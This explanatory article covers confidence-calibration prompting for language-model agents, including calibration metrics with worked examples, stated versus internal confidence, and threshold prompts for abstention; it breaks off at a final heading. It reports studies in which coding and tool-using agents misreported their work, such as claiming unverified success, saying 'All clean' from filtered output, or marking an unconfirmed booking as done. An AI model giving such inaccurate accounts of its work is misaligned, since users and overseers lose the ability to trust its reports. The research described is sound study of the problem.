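# Confidence-calibration prompting for language-model agents: what it reduces and where it fails

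## What a confidence prompt is and how calibration is measured

Confidence-calibration prompting means instructing a language model, in its prompt, to state how sure it is, to act on how sure it is, or to match its claims to its evidence. The developer edits the instructions without retraining the model. The aim is to reduce unsupported assertions, which are claims that a model presents as fact without adequate evidence available to it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models make such assertions partly because most tests give a wrong guess the same score as an honest "I don't know".

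Unsupported assertions can do more damage when the model is an agent, meaning that it works through a task in steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser and acting on the results. People who delegate work to an agent often read only its final message. In a multi-agent system, where several agents exchange messages or divide a task, another agent may receive that message and build on it. Such a transfer of a result is called a handoff.

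### Three kinds of instruction

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which a developer challenged an agent's account of its own work and the agent backed down. In one case, the agent had rebuilt a plugin for the coding program OpenCode. It tested the plugin in isolation, with a mock client in place of the real program, and initialization took 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that it "should start normally", but startup hung when the user tried it immediately afterward.

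A prompt could have changed that message in three ways.

The simplest instruction is to state a probability. The agent might then have written that the plugin had a 70% chance of starting normally. That figure is its stated confidence, the probability or verbal degree of certainty that a model writes in its output. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), counts both numbers ("90% confident") and phrases ("It is likely that...") as expressions of confidence. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence, which applies to one particular answer, from uncertainty, which describes how widely a model's beliefs spread over all the possible answers.

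Another instruction sets a confidence threshold. Kalai and colleagues propose the wording "Answer only if you are > t confident", followed by a penalty for mistakes large enough that answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above *t*. With *t* at 90% and a confidence of 70%, the agent should have said that it did not know whether the plugin would start. This is abstention, in which the model has a candidate answer but withholds it because it is too weakly supported. Abstention differs from refusing a dangerous request or declining a question that has no answer.

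The remaining kind of instruction asks the model to assess its evidence and does not require a number. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, wrote one for clinical questions. It requires the model to list the evidence present and the evidence missing, judge whether the evidence suffices, and avoid a definitive diagnosis or treatment if it does not. For the plugin, the model would list one isolated test with a mock client as the evidence present and any startup with OpenCode's actual services as the evidence missing. It should then conclude that the plugin initializes in isolation and that nobody has yet tried it with those services.

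Asking for a probability is useful only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. For a threshold to work, the model must make that estimate and also obey the cutoff. An evidence list depends on the model noticing what is missing, which is hard when it never thought of the missing test. Developers can also combine these instructions. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) ask for a confidence score, announce payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and add principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence."

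### Unsupported claims and false claims

The assurance about the plugin was unsupported even before it turned out to be false, and it would have been just as unsupported if OpenCode had started and the assurance had been true.

Yang and colleagues coded cases using this distinction. Some claims contradicted the record, as when one agent reported 14 pending to-do items but the directory held six old files and four new ones. Other claims went further than the record did. One agent ran a code checker, with the output filtered to lines containing the word "Checked", and announced "All clean." The remaining line showed that the check had run, but not whether it had found anything, and a later run found a formatting error. Of the 395 disputed claims, 56 stayed unclassified because the state of the work could not be determined from the records. In a separate random sample of 435 work reports, 37%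 contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or failed to support.

An agent can also reach the right result and still misdescribe its work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, count an agent as overclaiming if it says it read a file that its transcript shows it never opened, even if its review reached the correct conclusion.

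How much evidence is enough is a matter of judgment. One agent in the study by Yang and colleagues claimed that an installation command had created a file. The command normally creates that file, the file had been absent before, and the installation succeeded. The human annotators accepted the claim, but the automated detector flagged it because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. Under a strict evidence prompt, the claim would also count as unsupported, and the agent would need to make an extra check each time.

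The standard measures compare a model's confidence with outcomes and do not assess the grounds for it, so a lucky guess at 90% improves the model's score as much as a well-founded claim at 90%.

### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy at every level:

Pr(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*

Of all the claims a calibrated model makes at 80% confidence, 80% should be right. This requirement comes from weather forecasting, and Kalai and colleagues trace it to Dawid's 1982 work. On the days when a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain 30% of the time. Requiring only that the average forecast match the average frequency of rain is a much weaker condition.

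Suppose that a model answers ten questions and states its confidence in each.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 4 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 5 | 90% | wrong | 0.81 |
| 6 | 70% | right | 0.09 |
| 7 | 70% | right | 0.09 |
| 8 | 70% | wrong | 0.49 |
| 9 | 70% | wrong | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | wrong | 0.49 |

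Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, each group weighted by its size. The five answers at 90% were right 80% of the time, a gap of 0.10. The five at 70% were right 40% of the time, a gap of 0.30. Each group holds half the answers, so

ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence in each answer and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It doesn't require grouping the answers. The last column of the table adds up to 2.50, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Lower is better for both measures.

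ECE is the less robust of the two. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that its value depends on how many groups the analyst uses and how they are drawn, and that these choices can change which method scores better. Small samples also add noise. A model whose 90% claims are perfectly calibrated will still get at least one of five such claims wrong about 41% of the time, so the gap of 0.10 above is not evidence of overconfidence.

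### Discrimination

A model can be perfectly calibrated without helping a user find its errors. The model in the table answered six of ten questions correctly. If it had written "60%" beside every answer, its ECE would be zero because 60% of those answers were right, but the confidence scores would not help a user find the four wrong ones. Lin and colleagues note that a constant confidence equal to the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

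The constant lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The table contains 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71.

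Three ways of labeling the same ten answers show how the measures come apart.

| Confidence attached to the answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70%, as stated | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 80% and 40%, corrected to match accuracy | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Correcting the numbers fixes calibration but doesn't change discrimination, because the answers stay in the same order. Labeling every answer 60% gives a slightly better Brier score than the original labels, even though it carries no information about individual answers. A standard decomposition of the Brier score explains why. The original score of 0.25 equals 0.05 − 0.04 + 0.24, where 0.05 is the penalty for miscalibration, 0.04 is the credit for separating an easier group from a harder one, and 0.24 reflects the overall success rate of 60%. With a constant label, the first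 two terms are zero and the score is 0.24. A Brier score alone may therefore not show whether a prompt has improved calibration or discrimination.

The split also appears in real agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, asking each agent to rate its confidence after it finished a task. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination improved on a customer-service benchmark but not on GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks with web browsing and file handling, where it got worse in some of the newest models. The paper's printed formula for AUROC gives no credit for ties, so an agent that always reported the same confidence would score 0 instead of 0.5. Comparing AUROC figures across papers therefore requires checking how each one treats ties, particularly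 for models that use only a few round numbers.

### Coverage and false-answer rate

When a model may abstain, it also matters what share of questions it answers (coverage) and what share of those answers are wrong (the false-answer rate). If the model in the table answers only when its confidence exceeds 80%, coverage falls from 100% to 50% and the false-answer rate falls from 40% to 20%. If a model reports 60% confidence on every answer, any threshold lets through either all ten answers or none.

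The false-answer rate means little without coverage, the share of questions a model answers. Zong and colleagues put factual questions to GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. With no special instruction, it answered 97% of them, and 53% of its answers were wrong. When the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain, coverage dropped to 29% and the false-answer rate to 22%. Out of every hundred questions, wrong answers fell from about 52 to 6, and right answers fell from about 45 to 23. With the same instruction, Llama-3-8B, an older open-weight model, answered only two questions in a thousand. When the researchers asked for a best guess after each abstention, they found that GPT-5 mini had withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right.

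A prompt can lower the false-answer rate by helping a model spot its errors or by making it more willing to decline. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these two effects in a related task, refusing unsafe requests. They gave 13 models the same requests under eight families of system prompt. Prompt family had a much larger effect on willingness to refuse (partial eta squared, a measure of explained variation, of 0.29) than on the ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones (0.08). Prompts that told the model to answer only when the evidence supported it produced slightly worse separation than prompts that favored a direct answer. The result is only an analogy for abstention, because refusing a dangerous request differs from withholding a doubtful fact, and the three proprietary models were tested on only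 about 30 requests each. It is still a good reason to check discrimination figures before concluding that a prompt has improved a model's self-knowledge.

### From one model to a system

A confidence prompt is robust if it still works when the task, the other agents or the pressure on the model changes. Rabanser and colleagues measure the robustness of accuracy by dividing an agent's accuracy on reworded instructions by its accuracy on the originals. Most of their models lost little accuracy when tools failed, but the loss from rewording varied widely between models. For a confidence prompt, the improvement in calibration or the drop in unsupported assertions seen in the original test must persist under such changes.

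A robust improvement in one model does not determine the error rate of a system built from it. Suppose a prompt lowers an agent's average error rate to 10%, and a system takes the majority answer of three such agents. The system is wrong 2.8% of the time if their errors are independent, 10% if all three always err together, and 15% if exactly two are wrong whenever any is. Correlated errors, where several agents tend to be wrong on the same questions, are a realistic concern because agents may share training histories. Their agreement then adds little support for an answer.

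The same difficulty arises with steps in one agent's work. Lin and colleagues imagine two steps whose success depends on the same flip of a fair coin. A confidence of 50% at each step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the two gives 25% for the whole task. But the task succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other needs tails.

An average also gives every error the same weight, regardless of its consequences. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that declared a flight booking successful without taking the page snapshot that would have confirmed it. The agent then created two real calendar events marked "confirmed" and told the user everything was done. Much of the existing work on calibration does not cover such effects because, according to *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution*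 (2026), it has concentrated on the judgments of individual models, even where several agents are involved, and not on how the agents in a deployed system interact.

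## Asking a model how sure it is

A model has to state its confidence before that confidence can be used, whether in one model or in a system of several. The request is usually a few lines added to a question. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version. After each four-option question, the prompt asks for the probability that the answer is correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100. It defines 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. The model replies with a letter and a number in a fixed format that a program can read.

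A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing one. After a four-option question, it therefore has a probability for each answer letter, but nothing makes it report the probability of its chosen letter when asked how sure it is. It produces "95" the same way it produces any other text, because "95" is a likely continuation of the text so far.

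Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence on questions about academic subjects, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 reported 95 most often and was right on 85% of those questions.

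A scale from 0 to 20 worked a little better. Dai and Wang scored how much of the available information about correctness a model's stated confidence conveyed, with 1 meaning all of it. The shorter scale raised GPT-5.2's score from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89. Models still gave ratings near the top when the bottom of the scale was raised to 60, rather than spreading them over the new range.

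Stated confidence can still be fairly accurate on average. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.07, close to the 0.05 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller Google model, had an ECE of 0.34. Five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than someone who guesses at random and reports 25% every time. All the models received the same prompt, so these results do not measure the effect of its wording.

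### Before, with or after the answer

A prompt can ask for the number before the answer, in the same reply or in a later turn. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that the position determines what information the number can draw on. Before answering, a model can estimate only

Pr(right | question),

its chance of solving a question like this one. Afterward it can estimate

Pr(right | question, reasoning, answer),

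which can take account of a calculation that went badly.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared confidence stated before and after answering in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open-weight models, using 1,800 questions in each of three domains. Confidence stated after the answer was usually better calibrated and separated right from wrong answers better, although most gains were modest. The gains were largest in mathematics, where the working is long. On logic problems, however, the two proprietary models' confidence separated right from wrong answers better when stated before answering.

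It is less clear whether to ask for confidence in the same reply as the answer or in a later turn. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 was better calibrated when it gave both in one reply, with an ECE of 0.068 on trivia questions from TriviaQA, against 0.131 when asked in a second turn. The result varies among current models. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 TriviaQA questions.

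| Model | When the prompt asks | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | with the answer | 0.029 | 0.956 |
| DeepSeek Flash | in a second call | 0.133 | 0.920 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | with the answer | 0.048 | 0.937 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | in a second call | 0.075 | 0.959 |

The models made only nine and eight errors, so the differences in AUROC mean little. DeepSeek's ECE rose because its average confidence in the second call was 78%, although it was right 91% of the time.

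Meyer and colleagues then reworded the second request without changing its meaning. In one version, they asked for the probability of being wrong and subtracted it from one. Depending on the model and the wording, 4% to 9% of the answers crossed the 80% line, so rewording can change which answers are accepted when such a line is used to decide.

When a model is asked for its confidence in a later turn, the conversation already shows the answer as its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models the same answers either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message. When the models gave percentages, their confidence averaged 18 points higher for answers presented as their own, and ECE was 0.18 higher. Presenting the answer as the user's is therefore an easy correction, but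 this test may overstate its value. The researchers asked about all four options of each question in turn, so three out of four answers were wrong. With so many wrong answers, anything that lowers all of an overconfident model's confidence scores will improve ECE, even if it doesn't help the model tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Numbers or words

A prompt can ask a model to state its confidence in words instead of numbers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offered models ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each with a probability range beside it, which made the list a ten-point scale with verbal labels. "Likely", for example, meant 60% to 70%.

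If the phrases have no printed probability ranges, the analyst has to decide what probability each one means. Tian and colleagues took these values from a survey of 123 people. GPT-4's ECE was then higher with words than with numbers on TriviaQA (0.051 against 0.024) but lower on SciQ, a set of science exam questions (0.148 against 0.201). When the researchers instead set each phrase's probability to GPT-4's accuracy on separate questions where it had used that phrase, its ECE on SciQ fell to 0.028. The improvement came from the added accuracy data, which a developer could use to correct numerical confidence scores too.

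A model choosing its own hedges in ordinary prose might use "perhaps" differently from people and still use it consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this weaker requirement of consistency on 13 models and 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They sampled extra replies to each question and defined a model's internal confidence in a sentence as the share of those replies that did not contradict it. For each hedge, they averaged this confidence over one set of questions and checked how well the average predicted internal confidence on another set.

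For GPT-5, the mean error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its confidence hardly differed from one hedge to another. A user who has learned how much confidence a model's "probably" indicates on one task therefore cannot assume it indicates the same amount on another.

Much of the apparent consistency in how the models ordered their hedges came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, and the choice of hedge carried less information. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rank correlation between datasets was 0.86, but it fell to 0.39 when Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge.

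### Prompts that try to improve the number

The main variants add something before or around the request: alternatives, repetition, facts, a change of tone or a record of past mistakes.

Tian and colleagues asked the model for several guesses with a probability for each, then kept the most probable one. They based this on a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider other answers. With four guesses instead of one, GPT-4's ECE on SciQ fell from 0.201 to 0.056, but on TriviaQA, where it was already low, it rose from 0.024 to 0.041. The "AUC" in the study measures accuracy at different levels of coverage, and no AUROC is given.

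Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied a method in which the developer asks the model the same question several times, sometimes with misleading hints, and estimates confidence from how much the replies agree.

*Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a prompt that had the model list relevant facts and their sources, then reason over them before answering. The researchers reported a 23.5% reduction in ECE, mainly on a version of GPT-3 that is now several generations old. The figure covers two measures computed from token probabilities, not stated confidence, which the researchers had dropped from the comparison because it was the worst calibrated of the three.

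Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SteerConf*, varied the tone. Five versions of the prompt run from "very cautious" to "very confident", and each produces an answer and a confidence. The final confidence is

*c* = μ × κ_ans × κ_conf, with κ_conf = 1 / (1 + σ/μ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the five confidences and κ_ans is the share of replies that give the most common answer. Suppose that the five confidences are 50%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 90%, and that four of the five answers agree. Then μ is 0.74, κ_ans is 0.80 and κ_conf is about 0.82, so *c* is about 0.49. Both κ terms are at most 1, so the formula can only lower the average. That suits an overconfident model, but it could harm one like Claude Opus 4.6, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues found underconfident on all four of their question types.

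When GPT-4 was already reasoning step by step, the method lowered its average expected calibration error (ECE) over seven datasets from 0.107 to 0.072 and raised AUROC from 0.655 to 0.811.

*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a record of its own mistakes. The model first plays 50 rounds of a betting game with multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. In each round it gives an answer and a confidence *c*. With four options, it scores 30 × log₂(4*c*) if it is right and 30 × log₂(4(1 − *c*)/3) if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer gains 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer gains 60 and a wrong one loses 187.

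A player does best in this game by reporting their true chance of being right. A player who is right 70% of the time gains about 19 points per round on average by saying so, but loses about 14 by claiming 99%. The developer then puts the record of all 50 rounds at the top of the prompt for each new question, with an instruction to think step by step. This does not change the model's weights, but the game needs 50 questions with known answers.

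The table below lists retests that used stated confidence. Zhou and colleagues ran the retests on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, both with step-by-step reasoning, and averaged the results over five datasets. Fang and colleagues ran the others and averaged over trivia, academic questions and school mathematics.

| Variant | Model | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five guesses first | GPT-3.5 | 0.250 → 0.178 | 0.564 → 0.652 |
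| Five guesses first | Llama 3 | 0.122 → 0.186 | 0.565 → 0.541 |
| Repeated sampling | GPT-3.5 | 0.250 → 0.187 | 0.564 → 0.730 |
| Repeated sampling | Llama 3 | 0.122 → 0.139 | 0.565 → 0.652 |
| Cautious to confident | GPT-3.5 | 0.250 → 0.117 | 0.564 → 0.754 |
| Cautious to confident | Llama 3 | 0.122 → 0.075 | 0.565 → 0.745 |
| Facts first | Gemma 3 27B | 0.452 → 0.293 | 0.558 → 0.622 |
| Facts first | o3-mini | 0.101 → 0.106 | 0.720 → 0.713 |
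| Betting game and reasoning | Gemma 3 27B | 0.452 → 0.118 | 0.558 → 0.672 |
| Betting game and reasoning | o3-mini | 0.101 → 0.087 | 0.720 → 0.684 |

The large improvements in ECE were on models that started out badly calibrated. On o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, neither prompt changed ECE by more than 0.014, and both lowered AUROC.

Some of the gains are also less reliable than they look. Zhou and colleagues report GPT-3.5's starting ECE on the same set of math problems as 0.203 in one comparison and 0.101 in another. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tried the cautious-to-confident method on competition mathematics. It helped two small models but raised the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.149 to 0.463.

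The betting game accounted for only a small part of the full method's improvement in calibration. Averaged over four models, the full method cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.311 to 0.130. With only the instruction to think step by step, ECE fell to 0.166, and with only the game, it fell to 0.279. The full method also raised accuracy from 64% to 77%, almost entirely because of the reasoning. If a model's stated confidence stays at 90% while its accuracy rises toward that level, its calibration improves even if it is no better at recognizing its own errors.

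None of the models in the table dates from 2026. Meyer and colleagues ran a newer test of repeated sampling and found that it did much worse than stated confidence. They drew three further answers to each question and used the share that matched the original as the confidence. This gave an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.790 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.956 and 0.937 for the confidence the models stated with their answers. All three extra answers matched the original in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. Averaging the share with the stated confidence did not reliably help. Sampling was more useful for GPT-3.5, whose stated confidence was barely better than chance at picking out errors.

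### The gap between internal and stated confidence

Better wording may have limited effect because a model's internal information about likely errors is partly separate from the confidence number it writes. Miao and Ungar studied this in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three open-weight families.

Each layer of a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers that researchers fit to predict some other quantity. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the prediction rises as the activations move in that direction.

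Miao and Ungar had a model answer each question 50 times, with no mention of confidence, and fitted a probe to predict the share of right answers. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, this probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. They fitted a second probe to predict the number the model would state when a prompt asked how confident it was of solving the problem but told it not to solve it.

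The researchers then compared the two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

This figure alone is weak evidence of separation, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. A stronger test removed the ten activation directions that best predicted accuracy, and the probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance. In the reverse test, which removed the directions that best predicted stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%, so the separation is substantial but not complete.

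On this account, a prompt such as "be very cautious" can push the stated number up or down without making it depend more on the information in the model's activations about the question. The evidence comes from small models. In larger models, some of that information clearly affects the stated number, since Claude Sonnet 5 could not otherwise have reached an AUROC of 0.94 on trivia.

Miao and Ungar also argue that having a model solve a problem and rate its confidence in one reply makes the problem of unreliable ratings worse. When the prompt asked only for confidence, the average shift in activations from low to high confidence partly matched the direction of the shift from low to high accuracy, with a similarity of up to 0.26. Under the joint prompt, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the joint prompt asked for the confidence rating before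 the solution, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning had begun. The result therefore concerns the effect of being told to do both tasks and does not explain what happens when a model reasons first and rates its answer afterward.

The researchers used steering to control the model's stated confidence directly, which means adding a chosen direction to its activations while it writes. To find the direction, they asked a model the same questions under 11 framings, from extreme self-doubt to none. They then subtracted its average activations when it stated low confidence from its average activations when it stated high confidence. Adding this direction to Mistral 7B on competition mathematics raised its average stated confidence from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%.

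The final method used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of success on each question, then used steering to move the model's stated confidence to match that estimate.

| Model | ECE, stated confidence | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

Steering adds no information about errors beyond the probe's estimate, which a developer could show to the user directly. But the experiment shows that a model can fail to state information that its activations contain. Using that information requires access to the activations and a set of questions with known answers, so developers who can only prompt a closed model cannot use the method.

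Kale found a similar gap in five open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters. After the answer, the best probe beat stated confidence by 0.17 in ECE on factual questions, 0.06 in mathematics and 0.18 in logic. The ECE figures overstate the probes' advantage, because a probe trained on right and wrong answers from the same tasks learns the overall success rate, which the prompted model is not given. The AUROC gains of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.15 are better evidence that the models had information missing from their stated confidence. In *Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz De Araujo and colleagues, 2025), separate models trained to estimate confidence also outperformed the stated confidence of 12 language models across four styles of prompt.

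### Instruction tuning and reasoning

A base model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of good replies and often on people's preferences between replies. This training tends to raise confidence more than accuracy. In the six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, it raised the ECE of the probabilities for the answer letters by 0.13 on average, while accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points. Putting the question in the usual chat format raised the ECE by almost 0.03 more.

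The effect on stated confidence is less uniform. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of three models on three datasets. Tuning raised stated confidence in all nine comparisons. On grade-school science questions, Llama 3.1 8B was right 82% of the time both before and after tuning, but its average stated confidence rose from 49% to 90%. This improved its calibration, lowering ECE from 0.330 to 0.085, because the base model had been very underconfident. The ECE of stated confidence fell in six of the nine comparisons, while the ECE of the answer probabilities rose in all of them.

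Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuning also made stated confidence worse. Their result probably differs from that of Proskurina and colleagues because Sanz-Guerrero's group asked about all four options, while Proskurina's asked only about the one the model had chosen. A general rise in confidence hurts calibration far more when three of the four answers are wrong.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, generally state their confidence more accurately than ordinary models. The paper attributes the gain to this slow thinking. When ordinary models were given three examples of it to imitate, their calibration improved on both datasets and all three measures. Tian and colleagues found no benefit from step-by-step reasoning in 2023, but they used earlier models and much shorter chains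 of thought.

Reasoning seems to improve calibration only up to a point. Fang and colleagues found that instructing Gemma 3 27B to think step by step cut its ECE from 0.452 to 0.151. The same instruction slightly raised the ECE of o3-mini and gpt-oss-20B, which reason by default. ffrench-Constant and colleagues measured GPT-5's Brier score at three levels of reasoning effort: 0.141 at low, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. Repeated runs at a single setting varied by 0.006 to 0.016, so the standard setting was probably better than the low one, and the high setting brought no measurable further gain.

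## Telling a model to answer only when it is sure enough

When a model states 70% confidence, the reader has to decide whether to rely on the answer. A threshold prompt lets the developer make that decision in advance, by telling the model to answer only when its confidence is high enough. The argument for these prompts starts with how developers test language models.

### Why tests reward guessing

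Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model with probability *p* of being right averages *p* points by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing scores higher on average even when *p* is small. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam on which a sensible student would answer every question. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined worked this way. The tenth, WildBench, might give "I don't know" a little credit, but probably less than it gives an answer with factual errors.

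*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini comes first, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5 mini. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5 mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5 mini had scored lower because it declined more often, not because it was less able to answer correctly.

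Besides blaming grading, the researchers argue that a model trained purely to predict text will make factual errors even if its training data contain none, because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, such a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but the researchers infer that developers choose their methods partly by test scores that penalize doing so. Neither paper reports training the same model under both scoring rules to see whether it guesses less.

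### The threshold rule

The proposed remedy is to print the scoring rule in the prompt. In the 2025 wording, with a threshold of *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score from answering is then

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

Since 1 − *t* is positive, answering beats abstaining exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

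At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 70% it loses 0.2. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would make answering worthwhile from 67% upward.)

A developer can also work backward from the harm of a wrong answer to the threshold. If a wrong answer does *L* times as much harm as a right one does good, then *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). Suppose a correct assurance about the OpenCode plugin saves the user ten minutes and a false one wastes ninety. Then *L* is 9, and the agent should vouch for the plugin only if its confidence is above 90%.

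Following the rule reliably helps only if the model's confidence is accurate. In the earlier ten-question example, the model gave five answers at 90% confidence, and four were right. With *t* at 0.75, it would answer only those five and score 4 − 3 = 1, whereas answering all ten would score 6 − 12 = −6. With *t* at 0.85, the penalty for a wrong answer rises to 5.67. The model would still answer the same five, because 90% is above 85%, but it would score 4 − 5.67 = −1.67, which is worse than the 0 it would get for answering none.

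The 2026 paper's wording is easier to grasp. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0, and abstaining earns *t*. If abstaining earns three quarters of a point, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Subtracting *t* from these scores and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the scores under the older wording, so both versions rank any two models the same way. A model that always abstains scores 0 under the older wording and *t* under the newer one, so any model that scores lower would have done better by always abstaining.

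### Frontier models given a stated rule

Kalai and colleagues tried the newer wording on four leading models of 2025, again with SimpleQA. With one exception, each rise in the threshold made the models abstain more. They also tested a check that needs no threshold. The model answers twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they don't, "I don't know" replaces the answer. The table gives scores with a penalty of 1, so each score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

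| Model | Neither | Rule stated | Two-answer check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model. The two-answer check did about as well or better without mentioning the stakes, though it takes three model calls instead of one.

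At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four models scored below zero when given only the stated rule. They became more cautious, but not nearly cautious enough for the penalties.

### Adding stated confidence and principles

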